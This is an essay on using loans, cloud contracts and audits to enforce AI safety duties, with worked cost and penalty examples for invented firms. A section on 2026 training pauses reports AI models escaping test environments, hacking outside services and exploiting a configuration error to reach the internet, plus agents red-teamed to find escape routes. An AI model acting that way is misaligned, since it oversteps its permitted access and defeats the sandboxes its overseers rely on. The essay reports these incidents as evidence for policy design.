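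Competition law limits what providers can do together. If Hillside alone requires an evaluation certificate, it is normally just choosing its customers. If it agrees with its main competitors that none of them will serve Quill without one, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal boycott, even if the companies want to improve safety. A very large provider that sells its own AI models also takes a risk if it requires certificates only from its rivals, so it should require the same certificate for its own models.

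The EU Data Act, whose main rules took effect in September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. A customer can switch on no more than two months' notice, normally followed by a transition of up to 30 days. If a transition that short is technically impossible, the provider can extend it to as much as seven months. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, though they can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Services built mainly for one customer, which may include a cluster designed for a single developer, are exempt from some of these duties, including the ban on switching charges.

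A developer in Europe could use these rights to switch providers and escape a provider's safety terms, but the rights are less useful if moving is technically hard. OpenAI began moving its work to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still under way 17 months later.

The Data Act also affects security limits on large outbound transfers, because a departing customer has to take its own weights with it. The contract should lift the limit only for a move that two named officers of the customer have confirmed.

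### When a government owns part of the company

A government that has lent to a company or bought its shares gains when the company grows. Chen describes a US government deal with MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, in which the Defense Department acquired 15 percent of the company, became its largest shareholder, provided a $150 million construction loan and agreed to buy the output of a new magnet factory for ten years. If MP broke a condition of the loan, the department would have to decide whether to penalise a company that it partly owns and whose magnets it needs.

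The same problem could arise with an AI developer. If the government owned 10 percent of Quill, and Quill was worth $20 billion, a failed evaluation that cut Quill's value by 5 percent would cost the government $100 million. Unlike a private investor, the government would also have to deal with the consequences of a serious accident. Officials may still give the share price too much weight, because a fall in the price is visible immediately, while an accident might happen years after they leave office.

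Chen argues that federal support moves the risks of AI investment onto the public without giving it a matching share of the rewards. The shares the government has bought partly address this objection, since taxpayers gain if their price rises. Chen also objects that the government seldom uses its shares to influence how companies behave. He wants it to seek board seats, vetoes and worker representation, whereas the Trump administration's AI Action Plan rejects "extraneous policy requirements" on publicly funded projects.

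A board seat would give officials more information but also make them partly responsible for the company's commercial success. It would be better to separate these roles when enforcing a safety duty. One office could manage the shares, and another, with no target for investment returns, could decide whether the company had complied.

### When a cloud provider owns part of its customer

The FTC says the three partnerships it studied involved more than $20 billion of investment. The developers had to spend much of that money on their investor's cloud, which FTC staff call "circular spending". A provider that suspended such a partner would risk both its investment and those sales, as Amazon would if it suspended Anthropic.

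A cloud provider may be able to limit its loss if an AI developer it has invested in fails. In an internal document that FTC staff reviewed, one provider wrote that if its partner failed, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. Reselling would replace the lost sales but would not protect the provider's investment in the developer.

All three cloud companies develop their own AI models. According to the FTC staff, at least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Another company's internal document described the risk that cloud companies would "clone" their partners' research. A developer therefore has good reason not to give its provider a full evaluation report, which might reveal a model's weaknesses and how the developer built it. The evaluator could keep the report and tell the provider only which model it tested, when,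 and whether the model passed.

Some partnership terms could also serve safety. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on the provider's cloud. If Quill had accepted such a term, Hillside could refuse to launch a Quill model that lacked a certificate, delaying its release everywhere. But Hillside could also abuse the term to hold back a model better than its own, so it should have to launch any certified model within a fixed number of days.

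The study provides evidence about particular contracts but does not prove that the companies acted unlawfully. It relies on documents supplied up to September 2024, and some terms have changed since, including Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by a second FTC commissioner, agreed with only part of the study.

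### Are public conditions more legitimate?

Elected officials can set public conditions under a law, publish them and answer for them in court, whereas Hillside's directors are unelected and answer mainly to its owners. This is a strong argument for letting a public body choose the safety standard for AI models, even if a private provider applies it. The argument is weaker when an agency negotiates the terms privately under a vague law, because voters and courts then have little to examine.

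Conditions set by a government may not last, however. A 30-year federal loan spans at least seven presidential elections. President Trump revoked Biden's order on federal sites before any Energy Department tenant had signed a lease under it. A signed covenant would have survived the revocation, but a later government can agree to delete a covenant, as happened with Intel's clawback, or not enforce it. A new government can also withhold money. In 2025, the Trump administration froze foreign-aid payments, and organisations had to sue to be paid for work they had already done.

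Private terms can change even faster than public ones. From early 2027, either party to the SpaceX and Anthropic contracts will be able to end them with 90 days' notice, and a cloud company can rewrite its standard policy without asking voters. Public conditions therefore have a stronger claim to legitimacy, but neither kind reliably stays in place after the people who wrote it leave.

A drafter can make the removal of a public condition visible, for example by requiring the lender to publish its reasons 60 days before waiving a safety covenant. The drafter should not try to make removal impossible, because a later government may have won an election by promising it. Including the same safety duty in Hillside's contract with Quill gives the duty a second contractual basis, as long as that clause does not end when Cedar waives its covenant.

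### Which duties belong where

| Duty | Where to put it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings, power supply and limits on foreign ownership | Public loan | Officials can check them before paying, and they change slowly |
| Inspectors' access to the site for the life of the building | Public loan, with a flow-down clause | The loan can outlast several cloud customers |
| Customer identity, usage records and incident reports | Cloud contract | The provider deals with the customer and holds most of the data |
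| Protection of model weights | Both | The lender can pay for stronger defences, but the provider and developer must maintain them |
| Evaluation before a model's release | Both | A public body can choose the test, and the provider can suspend service |
| Sharing records between rival providers | Law | Some providers will not volunteer, and competition law may restrict those that do |
| Duties on developers that need neither loans nor rented machines | Law | They can decline the contract |
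| A ban on releasing a dangerous model anywhere | Law | The developer can run a copy on other machines |

When an evaluation duty needs both contracts, Cedar should first require Hillside to include the duty and a right of suspension in its contract with Quill. Cedar can withhold the first instalment until it sees the signed clause. Hillside then checks each certificate and suspends Quill if one is missing. Cedar reviews Hillside's record once a year but leaves the daily decisions to Hillside, because a loan office can't make them quickly enough.

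Cedar must also make sure that Hillside can afford to enforce the clause. Besides letting Hillside postpone its loan payments, Cedar should require Quill's minimum payments to continue during any suspension that Quill causes. Otherwise, if Hillside owes Cedar $4 million a month, a three-month suspension would let it defer $12 million but could cost it $90 million in payments from Quill.

Neither contract covers a developer that buys chips with its own cash. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to avoid duties on compute providers by classifying its computing as internal use, and they intended their scheme to complement regulation of developers. They also warn that developers may move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. Without such laws, a funder can impose duties on a self-financed developer only if the developer wants something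 else from the funder, such as public land or a government contract.

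## Setting the benefit and the penalty

A developer that wants a loan or a contract will compare the offer with the cost of the duties attached to it. After signing, it will compare the cost of keeping each promise with the risk of breaking it. A drafter can write both comparisons as short formulas and test them with rough numbers before negotiations begin.

### Two tests

A borrower has a financial reason to accept a condition if

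B > C

B, the benefit, is the money the borrower saves or gains each year by taking this funder's offer instead of its best alternative. C is the yearly cost of complying, beyond what the borrower would have spent anyway.

After signing, the borrower has a financial reason to comply if

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the funder detects a breach, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). F is the penalty, the amount the borrower loses if the funder detects it. G is the gain from the breach, which may be a cost avoided or income earned sooner. The test follows economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who weigh the likely punishment against the gain.

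Both tests assume the company cares only about money. Some companies keep promises because their staff believe in them, or because a scandal would drive away customers. A drafter can add the lost business to F.

A weak penalty also distorts the decision to sign. If Quill expects nobody to check, it can ignore the cost of complying and agree to almost anything. A borrower that accepts very strict terms without argument may have noticed that the lender cannot enforce them.

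### What a cheaper loan is worth

Suppose Quill decides to build its own data centre, and Cedar, the invented federal loan office, offers to lend it $10 billion. Quill would pay only interest for ten years and then repay the whole sum. Cedar would charge 6.5 percent and a bank 8 percent, so Quill would save 1.5 percentage points, or $150 million a year.

Money that arrives later is worth less today. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, the first year's saving is worth $139 million today, the tenth year's $69 million, and all ten together about $1.0 billion. That rate is realistic for a frontier developer, since thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt, which ranks behind its other borrowing, at around 8.5 percent.

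| | Complying costs $120 million a year | Complying costs $200 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Interest saved each year | $150 million | $150 million |
| Yearly gain or loss | $30 million gain | $50 million loss |
| Value today over ten years | About $201 million gain | About $336 million loss |
| Quill's decision | Accept | Decline |

Costs of this size are plausible for a duty to monitor models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing as the inference it monitored, though the figure varied widely between tasks. At that rate, monitoring would cost Quill about $120 million a year if it ran $600 million of such inference, and about $200 million if it ran $1 billion. Cedar should therefore ask how much computing Quill plans to run before setting the discount,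 because the cost of monitoring grows with the computing and the interest saving does not.

The benefit also depends on the repayment schedule. If Quill repaid $1 billion of the loan at the end of each year, its annual interest saving would shrink by $15 million each year, and the total saving would be worth only about $617 million today. An annual compliance cost of $120 million would equal the saving in the third year and exceed it from the fourth. Quill would then have a reason to refinance with a bank and drop the duty.

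### How large the penalty must be

Suppose Quill could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a model's evaluation and releasing the model ten weeks early. Cedar's loan has a margin ratchet that raises the interest rate by 0.25 points after a breach, which would cost Quill $25 million a year. Even if Cedar detected the breach at once and charged the higher rate for all ten years, the extra interest would be worth about $168 million today. Quill would still gain about $332 million.

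If Cedar has a 50 percent chance of detecting the breach, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.5). At a 10 percent chance, it has to exceed $5 billion. If Cedar collects the money three years after the breach, the $1 billion threshold rises to about $1.26 billion.

A small ratchet can still enforce a small duty. Cedar would notice a missing audit report almost every time, and skipping a $2 million audit would save Quill much less than $25 million.

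Private financiers have used much larger ratchets to protect themselves against slow growth. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report, describes a March 2026 deal that lets Anthropic issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments. The notes carry 9 percent interest, rising to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would cost Anthropic $1.68 billion a year. A four-point ratchet on Cedar's loan would cost Quill $400 million a year, with a present value of about $2.7 billion over ten years. That would deter Quill from skipping the evaluation even at a 50 percent chance of detection.

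Cedar could also use the discount as the penalty. At the start of the loan, losing the discount would cost Quill about $1.0 billion, just enough to deter a violation if the chance of detection is 50 percent. After five years, the remaining savings would be worth only $599 million. If Cedar could also claw back the $750 million that Quill had already saved, the penalty would be about $1.35 billion. New York law governs many large loans, and courts there generally refuse to enforce a payment far out of proportion to the lender's probable loss, so a requirement to return a subsidy is probably easier to defend than a fine.

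Quill must also be able to pay the penalty. If it has only $600 million left, a $2 billion penalty deters it no more than a $600 million one. Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Cedar could ask for a deposit, but if the deposit earns 4 percent while Quill borrows at 8 percent, every $1 billion deposited costs Quill $40 million a year. With a $120 million compliance cost, the total would be $160 million, which exceeds the $150 million benefit, so Quill would refuse the loan.

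With $30 million a year to spare, Quill could accept a deposit of up to $750 million. That deposit would deter the $500 million breach only if Cedar's detection rate were above two-thirds, and Cedar would have to pay for the extra inspections itself. That may still be cheaper for Cedar than a discount large enough to support a bigger deposit.

### What a pause costs under fixed payments

A duty to stop training after a failed safety test can cost a developer much more than an audit, because the developer may have to keep paying for its chips. For example, the SpaceX prospectus that Willison quotes describes a contract that costs $1.25 billion a month and requires 90 days' notice to leave.

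| What the developer does | Payments from the day it stops using the chips |
|---|---|
| Pauses for two weeks and keeps the contract | About $0.6 billion |
| Gives 90 days' notice | About $3.75 billion |
| Stops at the start of a 36-month commitment with no exit | $45 billion |

Some real contracts are closer to the last row. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, an average of about $1.4 billion a month, and can cancel only if Google seriously breaches the contract, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

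A pause can cost a developer less than the amount it owes, because it may find other uses for the chips. Tom's Hardware calculates that training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic manages its computing as one shared pool, and in the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term computing to keep up with demand. If it paused a training run, it could probably use some of the freed chips to serve customers and buy less short-term computing. It would save much less if the chips suited only training, or if the danger came from a model that customers were already using.

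### Whether payments already owed should matter

Suppose Quill pays only for the computing it uses, and a month of training costs $100 million. After allowing for the risk of an accident, the month's training is worth $80 million to Quill, so Quill stops and is $20 million better off. If Quill instead owes the $100 million under a take-or-pay contract, stopping saves nothing and loses the $80 million, so Quill keeps training. Take-or-pay therefore encourages training that a developer would not have bought by the month.

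Economists would object to the version of this worry in which Quill keeps training to get its money's worth. Money that Quill owes no matter what it does is a sunk cost, and a rational company ignores it. If a safety problem means that another month of training would leave Quill $50 million worse off than stopping, it should stop whether it owes $100 million or $10 billion.

The objection is right about payments that do not depend on what Quill does next, but volume milestones do depend on it. If Quill would lose a $200 million payment by installing chips late, it has a reason to accept the $50 million of harm and continue. AMD's warrants give OpenAI a similar reason to keep installing chips, and the Broadcom notes would cost Anthropic more if a pause made it miss its revenue conditions.

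Even truly fixed payments matter when cash is short. Suppose Quill has $600 million in the bank, owes $200 million a month and earns $150 million a month, so its cash will last a year. It pauses to repair a dangerous model, customers leave, and its income falls to $50 million a month. The cash now lasts four months. If the repair takes six months, Quill will run out of money before it finishes, even if the repair is worth far more than it costs. A well-informed bank would lend Quill the shortfall, but banks cannot easily judge whether a safety problem is fixable, so they may refuse.

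A default trigger can have the same effect even while the company has plenty of cash. Suppose Quill's loan had the same minimum ratio of income to debt payments as CoreWeave's, 1.35, and Quill had $420 million of income and $300 million of debt payments over three months. A pause that reduced its income by $16 million would push the ratio just below the minimum, and the lender could demand repayment of the whole loan. Many loans also contain cross-default clauses, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on others. Quill's managers could then rationally continue a risky training run to protect the few million dollars of income that keep the ratio above the minimum.

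Owners of a company close to bankruptcy also have less to lose from an accident, because their shares may soon be worthless anyway. Heavy fixed payments can therefore make a developer more willing to risk an accident while also making it harder for the developer to pause.

Anthropic has acknowledged part of this risk, warning in its filing that slower growth could strain its cash and make defaults more likely because many of its costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. At the end of September 2026 it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, well above the $69.8 billion of commitments due in the following year, Infobae reports. From then until the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year, although some depend on conditions that may never be met. A long pause in 2029 could therefore be much harder to afford than one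 today.

A lender that wants its borrower to be able to pause for safety should exclude a limited pause from the income ratio and extend any milestone dates by the length of the pause. A borrower short of cash might invent a safety problem to use this exception, so an independent evaluator should have to confirm the problem.

### The training pauses of 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer but continued smaller training and evaluations. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had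 caused "great cost and delays", but did not give an amount.

OpenAI stopped again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting.

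OpenAI decided for itself when the work was safe to resume. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses affecting its safeguards on released models, but that they had not verified the fixes. A lender whose loan agreement includes a pause clause would want that verification before agreeing to a restart.

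The pauses show that a developer with enormous computing needs can stop some of its training at short notice. Both pauses were partial, however, and much shorter than 90 days. The contract terms are not public, so the pauses do not show how much fixed payments discourage stopping. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI paid for idle chips, moved them to other work or needed anyone's consent, so multiplying the days paused by another company's monthly price would not give the cost.

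Anthropic has disclosed more about its payments, and it has also paused some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first pause came after two incidents made public in late July and halted the training of unreleased models for several weeks. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company also delayed a new base model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, by more than a month while it improved its defences against the theft of model weights. In December, the news aggregator AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) described another delay, of six weeks, that did not follow a particular incident. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

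These delays support the sunk-cost argument, at least for a company with plenty of cash. Anthropic's main stated concern was that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. In February 2026 it had withdrawn a commitment to pause if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). thezvi interprets its filing as a refusal to slow overall development unless the rest of the industry does too. A drafter should therefore include in C any loss from falling behind rivals. Putting the same duty on several developers would reduce that loss, although a rival that passed its safety tests could continue while Quill stopped.

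### Why lenders seldom call in a very large loan

So far, Cedar has imposed the penalty whenever it detected a breach. If it might let some breaches pass, the second test becomes

p × e × F > G

where e is the chance that Cedar enforces the penalty after detecting the breach.

Suppose Cedar's only remedy is to demand its $10 billion back. Quill has spent the money on the data centre, which would fetch $6 billion in a forced sale, so Cedar would lose $4 billion. Cedar would excuse the skipped evaluation instead, because it would keep receiving interest and might see a 5 percent chance of losing the same $4 billion later, an expected loss of $200 million.

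Quill can make the same calculation. Losing the data centre would cost it, say, $8 billion. But with a 50 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent chance that Cedar then enforces the penalty, Quill's expected loss is only $200 million, less than the $500 million it would gain from the breach. A $1.2 billion payment that Cedar would enforce nine times out of ten would deter the breach, because the expected loss, with the same chance of detection, is $540 million.

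Economists attribute part of this problem to incomplete contracts. No contract can cover every future event, and the parties can rewrite it whenever both prefer different terms. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Oliver Hart and John Moore, 1988) analysed how the prospect of later bargaining limits what a contract can achieve. If a forced sale would hurt both Cedar and Quill, they will probably agree on a milder remedy, even if the contract provides for the sale.

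János Kornai described a related problem in *Economics of Shortage* (1980), drawing on his study of state-owned firms in socialist Hungary. Managers took less trouble to avoid losses because they expected the state to cover them. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) that lenders seeking a profit can behave as the state did.

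Suppose Quill needs another $1 billion to complete its data centre. Cedar would recover $6 billion without this money and $9 billion with it. Cedar should lend the $1 billion because it brings in $3 billion more, even though Cedar will then have lent $11 billion and recovered $9 billion. The original loan is a sunk cost for Cedar, as the computing payments were for Quill. Ignoring sunk costs leaves a developer free to pause, but it also leads the developer's lender to forgive.

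In a deal announced in October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, UA.News reports. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom will cover any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount. If $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the financiers would still lose $16.5 billion. The equipment includes Google's specialised chips, which an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA expects to be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's. The financiers would therefore have a strong reason to give Anthropic more time to pay.

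A lender with hundreds of similar borrowers might still take a loss on one of them to show the others that it enforces its terms. This works less well for a public office that lends to two or three frontier developers, especially if closing a data centre would put people out of work. Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting credit among small lenders makes a threat to refuse further funding more believable, because none of them can easily pay for a rescue alone. But Quill would then need consent from more lenders for a genuine safety pause.

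Cedar would do better to rely on penalties that cost it little to impose, such as keeping a deposit, ending the interest discount or refusing the next instalment.

### Which borrowers strict terms drive away

Cedar also has to consider who will apply. Suppose it offers four developers the same $10 billion loan at 6.5 percent, with the full monitoring duty.

| Developer | Interest saved each year | Extra cost of complying | Decision |
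|---|---|---|---|
| Already monitors its models well | $150 million | $20 million | Accepts and changes little |
| Has a moderate amount to monitor | $150 million | $120 million | Accepts and changes its practice |
| Has a large amount to monitor | $150 million | $200 million | Declines |
| Can borrow elsewhere at 6.8 percent | $30 million | $120 million | Declines |

Cedar improves safety at only one of the four developers. The one that already monitors its models gets most of its discount for work it was doing anyway. The one with the most computing to monitor stays outside the scheme, as does the one with the best credit.

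Poor enforcement makes the selection worse. An honest developer declines if it would have to spend $200 million a year to comply, but a dishonest one with the same costs can sign, skip the monitoring and keep the $150 million. Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss found a comparable effect in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (1981), where higher interest rates drove away safe borrowers and left the bank with riskier ones.

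Severe penalties can also deter honest borrowers, because a lender may wrongly find a breach. If Quill saw a 3 percent chance each year of wrongly having to pay $1.2 billion, its expected annual cost of complying would rise by $36 million, from $120 million to $156 million, which is more than the loan saves. An independent appeal would lower that risk without reducing the penalty.

Leading developers have alternatives to a strict lender. Besides its cash, Anthropic has bonds rated one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. It also says selling shares to the public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding sources, UA.News reports. Such a company is paying partly to avoid conditions, so a lender that adds new ones has to offer a larger discount.

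Cedar could reach more of these developers by offering a choice. Suppose it added a second loan at 7.6 percent that required only incident reports and an annual audit. These duties would cost a developer $20 million a year, and the loan would save it $40 million a year in interest. The developer facing $200 million of monitoring costs would take this loan and gain $20 million a year. The one facing $120 million would still choose the loan with full duties, which gains it $30 million a year. The developer that can borrow at 6.8 percent elsewhere would decline both.

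## Checking compliance and acting on a breach

A penalty deters a breach only if the funder finds the breach and acts on it. The contract should name who will inspect the site, read the reports and send the notices. In the original example, Quill rents Hillside's data centre and runs its own servers there. If the lease now contains the flow-down clause that Larch Bank wanted, Quill must admit an auditor and repair serious faults. Checking and enforcement could then follow seven steps.

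| Step | Who does it | Who pays | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline inspection | An engineer Larch appoints | Hillside | A required control is missing before Larch pays out |
| 2. Regular reporting | Hillside and Quill | Each pays for its own | A report is late or contradicts other records |
| 3. Independent audit | An auditor Larch chooses | Hillside, through an account Larch controls | A test fails, or Quill refuses access |
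| 4. Notice of breach | Larch | Larch | Larch misses its own deadline for sending the notice |
| 5. Time to cure | Whichever company controls the fault | The same company | The auditor's retest fails |
| 6. Graduated remedy | Larch, or Hillside under the lease | The company at fault | The breach continues after the remedy takes effect |
| 7. Dispute | An independent expert | Both sides equally, then the loser | A company ignores the decision |

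### Inspections and reports

The baseline inspection records the site's condition at the start. Without that record, Hillside could later claim that a weak door or an unmonitored network link was already there when Larch approved the loan. The server halls are empty when Hillside finishes the building, so the engineer should return once Quill has installed its machines, and Larch should hold back the last instalment until then.

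The inspector's checklist has to be specific enough for a second inspector to reach the same answer. Two inspectors could disagree about "adequate access control", so the item should instead read "Every entry to a server hall needs a badge and a fingerprint, and Hillside keeps the log for a year".

Between audits, Larch relies on reports from the two companies. Every quarter, Quill might list its security incidents, overdue repairs and staff with access to the weights. A blank incident section could mean that nothing happened or that nobody checked, so if Quill has no incidents to report, a named officer should sign a statement that the company searched its logs and found none.

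AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes monthly reports on water, energy, pollution and jobs from every data centre that receives federal support. Outsiders can check these reports against meters and payroll records. Fewer such records exist for security, but Larch could, for example, compare Quill's list of authorised staff with Hillside's door log and ask about anyone who appears only in the log.

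Reports help only if someone has time to read them. The US health department enforces rules on protecting patients' records, and Mitch and colleagues found that its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, falling to 60 people at one point, while complaints and incidents rose. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group also concluded in 2010 that supervision of the environmental and social conditions on the bank's loans was inadequate in more than a third of projects. Larch should therefore charge Hillside an annual fee that pays for a security adviser to review the reports.

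Mitch and colleagues compared the health rules with other American security regimes. Nuclear operators follow security rules because they need a licence to run a plant. Electricity companies began with voluntary standards, which some did not fully follow. In 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout, Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise companies. High-risk chemical plants had to meet 18 performance standards until 2023, when the law that let the government enforce them expired.

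A lender cannot revoke a licence as the nuclear regulator can. It comes closest to that power before it pays out, when it can still withhold the money. If the borrower refinances, the lender's covenants can also lapse, as the chemical rules did. The comparison is better evidence of how a regime fails than of which design is safest, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies became. Mitch and colleagues drew no firm conclusion on that point.

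### Choosing and paying the auditor

Companies often choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and a second team repeated some of the measurements.

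Under the old rules, auditors tended to report pollution as just below the legal limit when it was higher. Under the new ones, they were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The better auditing also led the plants to pollute less.

Larch can copy most of this. It can choose the auditor, have Hillside pay a fixed fee into an account that Larch controls, and hire a second firm to repeat a sample of the tests. It may not be able to assign auditors at random, because only two or three may be qualified. A repeat test is also less informative in security than in pollution control. If the second firm finds an open network port that the first did not report, the first may have missed it, or Quill may have opened it later. The second firm should therefore examine the same dated system records as the first, as well as carrying out a new inspection.

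An honest auditor can still use a poor test. Mitch and colleagues describe evaluations of the scanning tools that check companies handling card payments. Some of the tools missed known weaknesses, and companies with serious unresolved faults received certificates. Larch's adviser could check for this by arranging with one Quill officer to plant, say, ten harmless faults before the audit. If the auditor found only two, Larch would know not to trust a clean report.

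The clause should also define what the audit covers and require the auditor to name any system that Quill did not let them examine. In 2024, the US health department's inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

### Who could do the audits now

Accounting and cybersecurity firms already inspect many data centres against general standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. They could check most of what Hillside controls, including entry logs, cameras and firewalls. But a site that passes such an inspection might still be unable to withstand a state hacking organisation. Testing for that requires people who can imitate state hackers, and many people with that skill work for governments. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to the US government's penetration testers, who break into systems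 to find weaknesses.

Assessors are scarcest for testing models. A few specialist groups do this work, including METR and Redwood Research, along with government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. None of them exists to serve lenders, and a bank cannot assume one will be available when its audit is due.

A shortage of assessors can undermine a whole scheme. The US government's programme for approving cloud services fell behind as applications grew, and some agencies used unapproved services instead of waiting. Larch would be similarly tempted to drop the audit if no auditor were available. The contract should require Hillside to book an auditor six months ahead and name two substitutes. It should extend the deadline only if Hillside can show that it asked all three in time.

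Funders can also share auditors instead of competing for the few available. If six lenders to a campus each ordered an annual audit, six teams would inspect the same machines. One team could send the same report to all six lenders, provided the lenders had agreed on a common checklist before signing.

Demand for audits will grow in 2028, when Illinois starts requiring them for AI developers. A loan signed before then can require audits sooner, which would give auditing firms a reason to hire and train staff early. Larch should accept the Illinois audit only for the duties it covers. An audit of a developer's safety practices might never examine Hillside's doors, and Quill's obligations under the loan should not shrink if Illinois later amends its law.

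On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

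A lender could make the same promise enforceable by copying it into a covenant. A developer that had signed the accord would find it awkward to reject an external audit as unreasonable. The covenant would have to specify who appoints the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether the lender receives the findings. It would also need a separate duty for the building's owner, since most data-centre owners and specialist GPU clouds did not sign the accord.

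### Notice, repair and the price of a waiver

If the auditor finds that former Quill employees can still log in to the system that stores the weights, Larch should send both companies a notice within a fixed time, perhaps five working days. The notice would identify the clause, the evidence and the deadline for repair. It should not describe the fault in detail, because a thief could use those details if the email were intercepted. The auditor can give them directly to Quill's security officer.

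Larch also has to enforce the deadlines it sets. If it accepts three late audits without comment, Hillside may argue that Larch has given up the right to object to the fourth. Loan agreements usually say that silence is not a waiver, but it is safer for Larch to object in a short letter each time.

The time allowed for a cure should depend on the fault. Quill can delete old accounts in a day, but rebuilding a network may take the full 90 days that Larch's covenant allows. For a slow repair, the contract can require temporary protection within 72 hours, such as cutting the faulty system off from the internet. Some breaches cannot be undone, such as the theft of a copy of the weights. For these, the contract should define a cure as closing the security hole, preserving the evidence and letting an outside investigator establish what happened.

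Lenders seldom demand full repayment when a borrower breaks a covenant, but they can respond in other ways. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, examined the filings of American non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008. Between 10 and 20 percent of the companies reported breaking a financial covenant each year. After a breach, companies spent less on acquisitions and equipment, reduced their debts and more often replaced their chief executives.

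Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009) described the bargaining behind these changes in an earlier version of the paper. Lenders almost always waived the breach but demanded concessions in return. When Digital Generation Systems broke a limit on its debt in 2005, its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million and raised its interest rate by a percentage point. They also halved its permitted capital spending and began testing that limit quarterly instead of annually. Across the sample, the chance that a company forced out its chief executive rose from about 1.5 percent a quarter before a breach to roughly 4 percent in the quarter after it.

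Companies that break covenants are often in trouble already, so they might have made the same cuts without any pressure from lenders. To account for this, Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, compared companies just on either side of a covenant's limit. If a covenant requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company with $1.05 billion is much like one with $0.95 billion, but only the second has given its lender the right to intervene. Using loans made between 1994 and 2005, they found that a breach reduced capital investment by about 13 percent.

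The effect depended heavily on the lender. Companies with a single lender cut their quarterly investment by 2.3 percent of their capital, compared with 0.3 percent for those borrowing from a large group of banks. Borrowers new to their lender also cut much more than long-standing clients. Large chip loans tend to come from groups of banks, so their lenders may put less pressure on a borrower than Larch could alone. A group can reduce this difference by giving one bank authority over the security covenant.

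These studies show that a lender can change a company's conduct by waiving a breach on conditions, without calling in the loan. However, their evidence comes from financial tests, where a company's accounts show whether it has passed, and the lenders mostly wanted borrowers to spend less. Larch wants Quill to spend more on security, so limiting Hillside's capital spending after a failed audit could delay the repair. Larch should instead ask for concessions such as a second audit after six months, or a deposit that it returns when Quill passes.

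Larch also needs to know what to ask for. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* used US census data on workplaces and found that companies in breach cut back mainly in side businesses and less productive sites. These cuts were concentrated among companies whose main lenders had experience in the industry. Few bankers have run a security team at an AI developer, so the adviser who reads the reports should also help negotiate the waiver.

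### Higher interest

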